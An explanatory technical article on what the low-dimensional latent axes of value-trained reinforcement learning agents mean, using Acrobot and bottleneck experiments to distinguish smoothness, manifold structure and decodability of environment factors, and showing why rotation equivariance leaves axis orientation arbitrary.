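# Smooth but uninterpretable: what the latent axes of value-trained reinforcement learning agents do and do not mean

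## Value functions, latent spaces and what it means for an axis to have meaning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents do this by compressing a description of their situation into a list of numbers and learning to predict future reward from that list. When the list is short enough to plot, the plot often looks orderly. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, found thin, curved bands of points along which predicted reward changes gradually, and remarked that the axes of those plots match no meaningful factor of the task. Whether these two observations conflict depends on what "smooth" and "meaningful" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one sense.

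### The task and its value function

Researchers usually write the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

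Acrobot is an MDP small enough to describe in full. Two rigid links hang in a chain from a fixed pivot, like an arm with a shoulder and an elbow, and a motor twists the elbow. Gymnasium's *Acrobot* documentation, which belongs to an open-source library of test tasks, lists four numbers that make up the true state:

- the shoulder angle $\theta_1$, which is zero when the first link points straight down
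- the elbow angle $\theta_2$, measured relative to the first link
- the angular velocity of the shoulder
- the angular velocity of the elbow

The agent can apply a torque of −1, 0 or +1. Each episode starts with the arm hanging almost still. Every step earns a reward of −1 until the free end rises above a target line, where $-\cos\theta_1 - \cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2) > 1$. The step that crosses the line earns 0 and ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 500 steps.

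The discount factor $\gamma$ gives a reward $k$ steps away the weight $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less. The discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards is the return, $G_t = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$. A value function gives the expected return and comes in two forms. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent with good estimates of $Q$ can act greedily, which means picking the action with the highest estimated value.

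In Acrobot the value has a simple reading. The physics involves no chance, so a fixed greedy policy reaches the target from a given state in some definite number of steps $n$, and

$$V(s) = -\frac{1 - \gamma^{\,n-1}}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting that Todorov and Sabatelli used, a state 11 steps from the target has value −9.6 and a state 101 steps away has value −63.4. The value is a count of the remaining steps on a compressed scale. It also obeys the Bellman equation, which in a deterministic task is $V(s) = r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. The value therefore never changes by more than 1 between consecutive steps of a successful Acrobot episode.

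### From observation to latent state

The agent does not necessarily receive the true state. In the current version of Acrobot, it receives an observation of six numbers: the cosine and sine of each angle, and the two angular velocities. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an encoder turns the observation into a vector called the latent state. A second network, the head, then turns the latent state into values or actions. For an Acrobot agent that estimates $Q$, the head produces three numbers, one for each torque.

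The encoder may need more than the latest observation. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the latent state as a function of the whole history, $z_t = \phi(o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots, o_0)$, and notes that a short part of that history is normally enough. For Acrobot, one observation is enough because its six numbers include the velocities. If the observations were photographs of the arm, the encoder would need more than one, because a single photograph shows the angles but not the speeds.

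Some designs add a bottleneck, a small layer of $k$ numbers through which all of the head's input must pass. Each of these numbers is a latent axis. In the 2026 bottleneck study, the Acrobot encoder produces 128 numbers, and the bottleneck reduces them to as few as two. With two, one can plot the latent state of every visited situation as a point on a page.

The dots tend to gather on a manifold. A set is a manifold of dimension $d$ if, near any of its points, $d$ numbers are enough to label the points continuously and without repeats. For example, the tip of a single rotating link traces a circle. Its position has two coordinates, but one angle is enough to locate it on the circle, so the circle is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space. In Acrobot, each cosine and sine pair likewise lies on a circle, which removes one degree of freedom per joint, so the six observed numbers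 trace out a four-dimensional manifold. *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (2019) makes the same assumption about robots and video games in general, treating their states as a smooth manifold inside a much larger space.

A value manifold is the thin curve or surface formed by the latent states of visited situations in an agent trained to estimate value. Each point on it is the agent's encoding of one situation. It is easy to confuse with the polytope studied in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues, 2019), which is the set of all value functions that a task allows, one for each policy. Each point in that polytope lists the value of every state under some policy.

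The latent axes are coordinates of the space around the manifold. If the dots form a curve in the plane, the natural coordinate is position along the curve, and neither the horizontal nor the vertical axis has to correspond to it. Value can therefore change gradually along the curve even if neither axis has any particular meaning.

### What can be smooth

Lipschitz continuity is the usual way to define "smooth" precisely. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $K$ such that the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ is never more than $K$ times the distance between $x$ and $y$. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) distinguishes a uniform version, with one $K$ for the whole space, from a local version, in which $K$ may differ from place to place. Lipschitz continuity is weaker than smoothness in the strict mathematical sense because it allows corners,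 but it rules out jumps, which are what matter for reading a plot of latent states.

The definition can apply to several parts of an agent:

- *The encoder.* A small change in the joint angles or velocities produces a small change in the latent state.
- *Value over the latent space.* Two nearby latent points have similar values. Echchahed and Castro count this among the properties of a good latent space, even where the two observations behind the points are far apart.
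- *A trajectory.* The latent state moves in short steps as an episode unfolds.

Value can be smooth over a latent space even when the encoder sends similar states to distant points. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* that when the only task is to predict the value of one policy, there is a trivial solution: the latent state is the value itself, and the head multiplies it by 1. Value is then perfectly smooth over the latent space, but two almost identical Acrobot states near the top of a swing can be far apart in it. If the next step from one state carries the free end over the line, its value is 0. If the arm just misses from the other and needs 40 steps to try again, its value is about −32. The latent state still changes gradually along each trajectory, by at most 1 per step.

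Near misses are only the dramatic case. The number of remaining steps is a whole number while the angles and velocities vary continuously, so the exact value function of a fixed Acrobot policy is a staircase, with a small jump at every edge. A proposition in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which such jumps cannot occur. Reward, transitions and policy must all be Lipschitz, and

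$$\gamma\,(L_P^s + L_\pi L_P^a) < 1,$$

where $L_P^s$ and $L_P^a$ limit how sharply the next state depends on the current state and on the action, and $L_\pi$ limits how sharply the policy changes from state to state. Acrobot fails on two counts. The reward jumps from −1 to 0 at the target line, and a greedy policy switches from one torque to another with nothing in between. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so failing them would not by itself prove that the value function jumps, but here the staircase settles it. The networks in these agents compute continuous functions, and their estimates round the stairs off. When a plot shows value changing gradually over the latent space, the thing that changes gradually is the agent's estimate.

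Smoothness also depends on how distance is measured. According to Gymnasium's version history, Acrobot used to report its angles directly, on a scale from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. When a link swings through the upright position, its reported angle jumps from one end of that scale to the other even though the link has barely moved, while the sine and cosine of the angle change continuously.

### What counts as an environment factor

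An environment factor is a variable of the true state that a person would name, such as a joint angle, a position, or whether a door is open. The factored MDP formalises this idea. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls a state space factored when more than one variable describes it, and *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses "factor" and "state variable" interchangeably. The structure becomes useful when each variable depends on only a few others. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an administrator who maintains a ring of computers, each either working or failed. If nobody reboots anything, a working machine is still working at the next step with probability 0.95 if its neighbour is working and 0.475 if its neighbour has failed. Machines elsewhere in the ring have no direct effect,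 so the transition probabilities can be stored in a few small tables instead of one enormous table.

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, give the version for continuous states, which is the one Acrobot needs. The state is a list $s = (s_1, \dots, s_K)$, and the transition rule is a product with one term per factor:

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} T_i\big(s_i' \mid \mathrm{pa}(s_i'), a\big).$$

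Here $\mathrm{pa}(s_i')$, the parents of factor $i$, are the factors one has to know in order to predict it.

Under this definition, Acrobot's transition rule splits into a product for whichever four coordinates one picks, because the physics is deterministic and the next value of any coordinate is a function of the current state and action. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer the joint angles to a scrambled alternative unless the parent sets are small. A person has to choose the factors, and reasonable people could choose differently. Gymnasium measures the elbow angle relative to the first link, but one could equally well measure the second link's angle from the vertical, $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, which appears directly in the formula for the target line.

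### Four grades of correspondence

Given a list of factors, a latent state can stand in one of four relations to each of them.

| Grade | What it requires | Acrobot illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned | One latent axis carries the factor and nothing else, up to reordering the axes and rescaling each by itself | The latent axes are $3\theta_1$ and $-\theta_2$ |
| Linearly decodable | A weighted sum of latent axes gives the factor, though no single axis need carry it | The axes are $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, and half their sum is $\theta_1$ |
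| Nonlinearly decodable | Only a curved function of several axes gives the factor | The axes are $\cos\theta_1$ and $\sin\theta_1$, and an arctangent recovers $\theta_1$ |
| Absent | No function of the latent state gives the factor | The only axis is the height of the free end, which leaves the joint velocities open |

The rescaling in the top row can be nonlinear. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues accept any invertible function that acts on one axis at a time. An axis equal to $\theta_1^3$ would therefore count as aligned with the shoulder angle, although no weighted sum of the axes returns $\theta_1$ exactly, so meeting a stricter grade does not always mean meeting the weaker ones.

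The same vector can have different grades for different factors. Acrobot's raw observation is axis-aligned for the two velocities but only nonlinearly decodable for the two angles. The grade also depends on which factors are listed. A latent state with axes $\theta_1$ and $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ is axis-aligned if the factors are the angles of both links from the vertical. If the second factor is instead Gymnasium's elbow angle, $\theta_2$, it is only linearly decodable, as the difference between the axes.

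Two latent axes can align with at most two of Acrobot's four factors, regardless of training. A continuous encoder with two outputs also cannot keep all four factors recoverable over a full four-dimensional range of states, because it must map some different states to the same point. The states a trained agent visits may lie close to a lower-dimensional set, and whether all four factors are recoverable there is an open question until someone measures it. In practice, this means training a probe, a small model that predicts a factor from the latent state, which gives a score rather than a yes or no.

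### Meaning that is not an environment factor

Suppose a latent axis tracked the number of steps left before the free end crosses the line. Anyone could understand that axis, but it would match none of the four state variables. It would also depend on the policy, since a less skilled policy would need more steps from the same angles and velocities. The value-as-latent agent is the extreme case. A person can read its single axis at once, but that axis does not in general determine either the arm's pose or its speed.

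So calling an axis "uninterpretable" is incomplete without saying what it failed to match. Todorov and Sabatelli's remark concerns factors of the environment, and an axis for distance to the target would fail that standard. A looser standard would admit any quantity that a person can name and compute, including the height of the free end and the number of steps remaining. The stricter standard is more useful for finding out which features of the situation an agent's value estimate depends on. Finding that an axis follows predicted success shows only what the agent was trained to compute, which was already known.

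The difference has practical consequences. Echchahed and Castro use the example of a simulated car in a city, for which traffic lights and other vehicles matter and the type of roadside tree does not. If the car's value estimate falls gradually as it approaches a busy junction, the cause might be the traffic, or it might be a row of trees that happens to stand at every busy junction in the training city. The plot of latent states could look equally orderly in both cases, but if the estimate depended on the trees, the car would behave very differently in a city without them.

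## What trained agents show: smooth surfaces with unlabelled axes

Todorov and Sabatelli studied how few numbers an agent can use to represent its situation without lowering its score, and their plots of smooth bands came out of that work. They did not set out to learn what the latent axes mean, so their evidence on that question is much weaker than their evidence on how many numbers an agent needs.

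### The orthogonal bottleneck

The agents are ordinary ones with a bottleneck between encoder and head. A matrix $B$ with $D$ rows and $k$ columns reduces the encoder's output $z$, a vector of $D$ numbers, to a vector $h$ of $k$ numbers:

$$h = B^\top z, \qquad B^\top B = I_k.$$

The condition on the right makes the columns of $B$ orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Todorov and Sabatelli drew $B$ at random before training and kept it fixed. They trained only the encoder and the heads, using the learning algorithm's usual objective with no extra term.

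In Acrobot $D$ is 128, so each latent axis is a weighted sum of 128 encoder outputs, with random weights given by $B$. This randomness does not by itself prevent the axes from matching factors, because the encoder learns with $B$ already in place and can arrange its outputs so that the sums carry whatever it is able to compute. The paper also proves that, from the same starting point, gradient descent through a fixed orthonormal $B$ changes the map into the bottleneck exactly as it would change an ordinary trainable layer with $k$ outputs.

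The right angles do matter for training. When a plain random matrix of the same size replaced $B$ on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, with $k = 8$, the encoder's outputs grew rapidly in magnitude and the agent scored worse.

### How few numbers are enough

The experiments cover five groups of tasks: Classic Control (CartPole and Acrobot), miniature Atari games called MinAtar, five full Atari games, four simulated robots, and the ten robot-arm tasks of Meta-World MT10. The Classic Control agents use DQN, an algorithm that learns $Q$ and acts greedily on it. The MinAtar and robot agents use PPO, which trains one head to choose actions and another to estimate value. Todorov and Sabatelli ran every configuration with 10 random seeds and compared it with an agent that had no bottleneck. They kept the training settings that suited the agent with no bottleneck, which if anything put the bottlenecked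 agents at a disadvantage.

In Classic Control, agents restricted to two numbers ($k = 2$) match the unrestricted agent, agents with $k = 1$ do clearly worse or fail, and a larger $k$ brings no benefit. MinAtar agents receive images instead of angles and velocities, but they also reach full performance with a $k$ of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the game.

The harder tasks mostly need more. For each of them the authors list one bottleneck size that fell short and one that recovered full performance:

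| Task | Encoder outputs | $k$ that fell short | $k$ that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk (Atari) | 512 | 1 | 2 |
| Battle Zone (Atari) | 512 | 4 | 8 |
| Name This Game (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Phoenix (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 128 |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 128 |
| Reacher (robot) | 256 | 2 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 256 | 4 | 14 |
| Pusher (robot) | 256 | 2 | 16 |
| Humanoid (robot) | 256 | 6 | 18 |

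The sizes in the last column were chosen at or above the point of recovery, so they are upper bounds on the smallest sufficient $k$. For Phoenix, that $k$ could be anywhere from just above 8 to 128. Since 128 is a quarter of the encoder's output, "low-dimensional" covers a wide range here.

The required bottleneck size seems to depend more on the task than on the network. With $k = 8$ on Humanoid, the learning curves for different encoder widths nearly coincided, though performance was slightly worse at the largest width, 1,024. On Meta-World, a single agent with $k = 24$ did modestly better across the ten tasks than the agent without a bottleneck.

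A latent space with 18 or 128 axes can't be plotted on a page. The thin, smooth surfaces come from two small tasks, Acrobot and the MinAtar game Freeway, in which the agent crosses a road between moving cars. The latent states of a Humanoid or Phoenix agent might look similar, but that is an extrapolation.

### The plots

To make the plots, Todorov and Sabatelli recorded the bottleneck's output during evaluation episodes and drew one dot for each visited pair of state and action. With $k = 2$, the dots for both tasks gather on a thin band and leave most of the plane empty. The authors coloured the dots in three ways:

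- *By estimated value.* The colour changes gradually along the band.
- *By action.* Each action occupies a recognisable region, though the regions partly overlap.
- *By time, for a single episode.* The Acrobot agent moves fairly steadily from the low-value end towards the high-value end. The Freeway agent goes back and forth over the same stretches as it waits, positions itself and crosses.

Some of this order follows from the design. The head computes its output from $h$ alone, so the estimated value of each action is a continuous function of position in the plot. The colour could still change steeply from place to place, but it could not be scattered at random. The same holds for the Acrobot agent's greedy choice of action. The steady drift of an Acrobot episode is more informative, though something like it is expected because every step of a successful episode brings the goal one step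 closer.

With $k = 3$ the dots stay close to a two-dimensional sheet, with a little thickness in the third direction. Estimated value does not vary with that thickness, and the paper infers that the representation is effectively two-dimensional even when it has room for more. This is hard to reconcile with the band at $k = 2$ being strictly one-dimensional. If the head needed only position along a curve, the encoder would have no obvious reason to spread the dots into a sheet when given a third axis. We would also expect $k = 1$ to work, unless training through a single number is difficult for some other reason. More likely, the band's width matters, perhaps for choosing the torque, even though the band looks thin.

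The paper has no direct estimate of the surface's dimension that could settle this. It reports effective rank, the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum after subtracting the mean from the latent states. But effective rank counts straight directions. A circle has an effective rank of 2, so a curved band can use both axes fully and still be one-dimensional.

### The remark about the axes

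Todorov and Sabatelli never coloured the dots by an environment variable, such as the shoulder angle, the elbow's velocity or the position of a car. They also used no probe or correlation to score how well an axis matches a factor. Their statement that the axes do not correspond to meaningful factors is a remark in the discussion section. For future work, they suggest combining bottlenecks with encoders that represent separate objects.

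The omission is unfortunate because the design does not determine in advance how the latent space would look when coloured by a joint angle. The head has to compute value from $h$, but $h$ need not retain $\theta_1$. Colouring by known variables is also an established practice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work on the latent spaces of DQN agents in which researchers recorded hand-crafted features, such as the agent's position, alongside the latent states. They used those features to identify clusters and concluded that the agent had learned to group states hierarchically.

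The remark is probably right, since ordinary value training doesn't explicitly reward aligning axes with variables. But it is only about axes, so the elbow angle, for example, could still be linearly decodable, nonlinearly decodable or absent. These possibilities would mean very different things for anyone trying to understand the agent, and the published plots are compatible with all three.

The paper also reports performance over 10 seeds but shows only one set of plots per task and does not compare their shapes across seeds, so it is unclear how similar the plots would be if the agents were retrained.

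### Which states end up in the plot

The thinness of the band poses another difficulty. The dots come from evaluation episodes in which the Acrobot agent acted greedily. Because neither the physics nor the policy was random, the starting state determined the entire episode, and the starting states were all nearly alike. The visited states therefore form a bundle of paths through a four-dimensional space. These paths begin at almost the same point and, when the agent succeeds, end at the same target line.

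Any continuous encoder that does not stretch distances too much maps a narrow bundle of paths to another fairly narrow bundle. An encoder with random weights might do this just as well as a trained one. So the thin band could reflect what value training does to the latent space, or how little of the state space a competent agent visits.

It is uncertain how narrow the Acrobot bundle is, because a chain of two swinging links is sensitive to small differences, and episodes that start almost alike may drift apart after a few swings. The sampling explanation also looks weaker for Freeway, where the cars move regardless of what the agent does, so the agent can be in the same position with many different arrangements of traffic. If the band stays thin across all those arrangements, the encoder is probably discarding a lot of information.

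*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the states an agent can reach lie on a manifold whose dimension grows at most linearly with the number of action dimensions, regardless of the dimension of the full state space. The proof covers deterministic tasks with continuous actions and wide two-layer networks, so it does not apply directly to Acrobot's three discrete torques. But it does show that the reachable states can be low-dimensional before any encoder processes them.

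One way to avoid this problem is to choose the states independently of the agent. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) passed the same 10,000 evenly spaced states of a simple task called Pointmass through the encoder before and after training. An encoder trained only to predict its own next latent state gave similar codes to different states and lost the layout of the environment. Adding a term that favours orthogonal features helped the encoder capture the layout better. Because the states were the same each time, the difference must come from the encoder. However, the plots were made with t-SNE, which rearranges points on a page so that neighbours stay together, so their axes are not latent axes and can't be interpreted.

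The same check on Acrobot would run a grid of angles and velocities through the trained encoder. If every grid point still landed on a thin band, the encoder would be producing the thinness. If the points filled a broad region, much of the published band's thinness would come from the states the agent tends to visit.

### Agents whose surfaces carry task variables

Other researchers looked for named variables in an agent's latent space and found them. In *Geometry of Abstract Learned Knowledge in Deep RL Agents*, Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and colleagues (2023) trained deep reinforcement learning agents on a task from neuroscience. The agent moves along a virtual corridor while towers appear now and then on the left and right walls, and at the end it must decide which side had more (Indiana University, *Behavioral experiments*). Neuroscientists had already recorded from mice on such a task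 and found that physical and abstract variables varied in an orderly way over a low-dimensional surface of brain activity. Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues found that a low-dimensional manifold spanned by task variables could also describe the agents' activity.

This is consistent with the remark about Acrobot and Freeway. "Spanned by task variables" means that the variables label places on the surface, which they can do even when every latent axis mixes several of them. In terms of the four grades, this suggests that the variables are at least nonlinearly decodable.

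The task also makes such a result likely. No single view of the corridor shows how many towers have appeared so far, so an agent can only choose correctly by luck unless it keeps some version of the count in memory. An Acrobot agent doesn't need to keep each joint angle separate, as long as it can tell how far it is from the goal and which way to push. Whether a variable appears in the latent state may depend largely on whether the agent can solve the task without it.

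The strategy an agent learns may also affect how its internal states are organized. *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices* compares agents that learned different strategies for the same gambling-like task. The high-performing agents' internal states separated safe situations from risky ones in a low-dimensional representation, while those of the overly cautious agents were more entangled. "Safe" and "risky" are categories a person would name, but they are also close to the quantity the agents had to learn about, so this is a weaker kind of match than a match with a joint angle.

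### Whether the surface is a manifold

Calling the surface a manifold implies that it has the same dimension throughout each connected piece. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) tested this for an agent that collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. The agent processes images with a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The researchers ran the trained agent 250 times and collected about 4,500 latent states.

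Their test counts neighbours. On an $n$-dimensional surface, the number of evenly spread sample points within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows in proportion to $r^n$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log v(r) \approx \log K + n \log r,$$

where $v(r)$ is the volume around the point, which the count of neighbours stands in for, and $K$ is a constant. The slope of the line is the local dimension. The researchers call the full curve the volume growth transform and fitted a slope separately at each latent state.

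The slopes fell into four clusters, the lowest at 6 to 8 and the highest at 14 to 21. For some points, the curve flattened and then steepened again, as it would for a point on a thin flare joined to a thicker body. Curry and colleagues conclude that the latent space is a stratified space, made of pieces of different dimension joined together, like a disc with a line attached to its edge.

They also inspected images from the game. Those from the low-dimensional clusters tended to come from early in an episode and show few spotlights, while those from the highest-dimensional cluster often showed many. In two episodes that they followed step by step, the local dimension jumped near the moments when the agent collected a coin. If this holds up, the shape of the latent space reflects a nameable feature of the environment that no axis represents. So far the evidence is limited to sample images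 and two episodes.

The exact estimates are uncertain. When the researchers fixed the range of distances instead of the range of neighbour counts, the estimates ran from 6 to 45. Also, 4,500 points are few for fitting a 20-dimensional shape. Uneven sampling is a problem here too, because the method assumes that points are evenly spread near each latent state. If an agent visits one region rarely and the region next to it often, the neighbour count climbs steeply as the ball reaches the busy region, which raises the slope even when the points lie on a manifold.

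In a follow-up, *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) tested several estimators on an artificial shape of known dimension, a flat two-dimensional room joined to a winding one-dimensional corridor. Even with uniform sampling, some methods overestimated the dimension in places and others underestimated it. They advise treating differences between regions as informative and absolute values with caution. Volume growth detected the drop in dimension from room to corridor, but it gave a slope close to 2 at the point where the two meet, so it could miss the junction.

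None of this refutes the Acrobot plots, because the spotlight agent has no narrow bottleneck, and the researchers examined its first transformer block, which may still hold details that later layers discard. A two-number bottleneck cannot have a local dimension above 2, but it could be a line in some places and a two-dimensional patch in others. "Value manifold" is a convenient name for something whose local dimension nobody has measured.

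### Maps of policies

The plots in *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025) look much like the Acrobot ones, but each point represents an entire policy. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues generated tens of thousands of policy networks with random weights, kept the 10% whose actions differed most from those of their neighbours, and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses its input to a few numbers and one that reconstructs the input from them. The reconstructed policy had to choose similar actions to the original but could have quite different weights. The highest compression ratio was about 120,000 to 1.

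Each point on the resulting map represents a complete way of behaving, whereas a point on a value manifold represents a single situation. Todorov and Sabatelli cite the work for a similar conjecture, that the number of dimensions depends more on the environment than on the network's size.

The policy maps are easier to interpret than an Acrobot bottleneck, which has no way to turn a latent point back into a situation. The second network behind the policy maps can turn any latent point back into a policy, so Tenedini and colleagues laid a grid over the latent space, ran the policy at each grid point and coloured the point by the reward it earned, repeating this for several rewards on the same task. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, one reward favours speed and another favours height, so the coloured maps show roughly where the fast policies and the high-climbing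 ones are.

The maps still depend on the sampled policies. With medium-sized networks and two latent axes, policies from the map matched the best of the training set on the standard Mountain Car task. On the height task they reached only 44% to 71% of the best, depending on the size of the training set, which the paper attributes to the scarcity of such behaviour among the random policies. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the trouble to how policies are chosen and compared. Two policies can pick almost the same action in every state and still end up in very different places, because small differences add up over an episode. Selecting policies by their actions also often discards rare ones that perform well. The paper's replacement method compares the states that policies visit, which gives a different map of the same environment.

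### What a plot can settle

Colouring a latent plot by a known variable can show fairly definitively that the latent state does not always determine that variable. If even one pair of Acrobot situations with clearly different elbow angles lands on the same point, no function of the latent state can recover the elbow angle in general, and the head cannot respond to the difference between the two situations.

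A positive answer is harder to trust. As an Acrobot agent swings higher, time passes, the arm gains energy and the number of remaining steps falls, so colouring the band by any of these would probably produce much the same gradient as colouring it by value. Separating them requires states where these variables don't change together, such as when the arm has plenty of energy but is badly placed to reach the line. A skilled greedy agent may rarely visit such states, so its competence can keep the variables correlated, as in the example of the roadside trees.

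Even when a surface clearly matches a task variable, the match does not show what role the surface plays in the computation. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks with internal memory that were trained to remember a location on a track. The two main directions of activity formed a loop that mapped onto places along the track, and similar structures appeared across random seeds. The loop was readable even though individual units typically responded to a mixture of variables such as location and speed. The paper calls this evidence correlative because it does not establish that the low-dimensional loop is enough to explain what the network computes, and it goes on to develop more direct tests of what the apparent latent variables do.

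## Theory: why training leaves the choice of axes open

There is a mathematical reason to expect latent axes to mix several variables, as the units in those memory networks did. Rotating the latent space about its origin doesn't change what the agent does, as long as the head is adjusted to match, so ordinary value training doesn't favor one orientation over another.

### Turning the latent space

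The head starts by multiplying the latent state $h$ by a weight matrix $U$, so everything it computes afterwards depends on the product $Uh$. Let $R$ be a rotation, which is a matrix that turns the $k$-dimensional latent space rigidly and satisfies $RR^\top = R^\top R = I$. Now build a second agent by replacing $h$ with $R^\top h$ and $U$ with $UR$. Its head computes

$$(UR)(R^\top h) = U(RR^\top)h = Uh.$$

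The second agent differs from the first only in the coordinates of its latent states. It gives the same values for every observation, so it has the same loss and chooses the same actions. Distances between latent states are also the same, because $\|R^\top h_1 - R^\top h_2\| = \|h_1 - h_2\|$. A thin band therefore stays just as thin, and estimated value changes along it at the same rate.

So the two finished agents are equally good, but training might still reach one more easily than the other. To check this, write the last layer before the head as $h = A\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the vector of features entering that layer and $A$ is a matrix of trainable weights. The rotated agent has $A' = R^\top A$ and $U' = UR$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is equal for the two agents, so the chain rule gives

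$$\nabla_{A'}\mathcal{L} = R^\top \nabla_A \mathcal{L}, \qquad \nabla_{U'}\mathcal{L} = (\nabla_U \mathcal{L})\,R.$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then takes the rotated agent to

$$A'_1 = R^\top A_0 - \eta R^\top \nabla_A \mathcal{L} = R^\top (A_0 - \eta \nabla_A \mathcal{L}) = R^\top A_1,$$

and $U'_1 = U_1 R$ in the same way. The earlier layers of the encoder receive identical gradients, because the rotation cancels on the way back. After one step the second agent is still an exact rotated copy of the first, and repeating the argument extends this to any number of steps.

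*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) calls this property rotation equivariance and proves it for stochastic gradient descent on a fixed sequence of data batches. It also holds with momentum. Extending this to reinforcement learning takes one more step, because the agent's actions determine its data. The original and rotated agents compute the same values, so with the same random numbers they take the same actions and collect the same data. DQN also uses a delayed copy of the network to calculate its training targets, but the rotated agent's delayed copy is a rotated version of the original agent's.

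Replacing $h$ with $Mh$ and $U$ with $UM^{-1}$ gives an equally good agent for any invertible matrix $M$. But gradient descent carries $A$ and $MA$ along matching paths only if $M^\top M = I$, so stretching the latent space can change how training proceeds, but rotating or reflecting it can't.

### The bottleneck's own proof

A similar calculation lies behind the result of Todorov and Sabatelli that a bottleneck with a fixed orthonormal $B$ trains like an ordinary layer. If $W$ is the encoder's final weight matrix, the map into the bottleneck is $A = B^\top W$, and the chain rule gives $\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = B\,\nabla_A \mathcal{L}$. Multiplying the update of $W$ by $B^\top$ gives

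$$A_{t+1} = A_t - \eta\, B^\top B\, \nabla_A \mathcal{L} = A_t - \eta \nabla_A \mathcal{L}.$$

$B$ has dropped out of the update. It affects $A$ only through the starting value, $A_0 = B^\top W_0$.

Todorov and Sabatelli obtained $B$ by a QR decomposition of a matrix of Gaussian random numbers, which makes $B$ and any rotated version $BR$ equally likely, apart from sign conventions. If the head's initial weights have the same symmetry, as independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance do, then every starting point is exactly as likely as each of its rotated copies. Gradient descent takes rotated starts to rotated finishes, so we can infer from the proof that the trained latent space is as likely to have one orientation as any other, although Todorov and Sabatelli do not claim this. The shoulder angle might lie along the horizontal axis in one run, but only by chance.

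The initial weights are often only approximately symmetric. Some programs draw each weight uniformly from an interval, which fills a square instead of a round cloud. But the corners of the square have nothing to do with joint angles.

### How a rotation changes the score

Suppose a two-number bottleneck retains two factors, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Turning the axes by an angle $\theta$ gives

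$$h_1 = f_1\cos\theta + f_2\sin\theta, \qquad h_2 = -f_1\sin\theta + f_2\cos\theta.$$

A common score for the match between an axis and a factor is $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that a straight-line prediction from the axis explains. (This $R$ is unrelated to the rotation.) For $h_1$, $R^2$ is $\cos^2\theta$ with $f_1$ and $\sin^2\theta$ with $f_2$.

| Angle $\theta$ | $h_1$ alone predicting $f_1$ | $h_1$ alone predicting $f_2$ | Both axes predicting either factor |
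|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 15° | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

After a 45° rotation, every pairing of an axis with a factor scores 0.5. Both factors can still be recovered exactly, as $f_1 = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f_2 = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. They are no longer axis-aligned but are still linearly decodable, and the agent behaves the same.

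Unequal variances make the scores more misleading. If $f_1$ has three times the standard deviation of $f_2$, then at 45° both axes score 0.9 with $f_1$ and 0.1 with $f_2$. A researcher who checked the axes one at a time would probably conclude that the agent had encoded $f_1$ twice and nearly ignored $f_2$. Yet the difference of the two axes still gives one factor exactly, and their sum gives the other.

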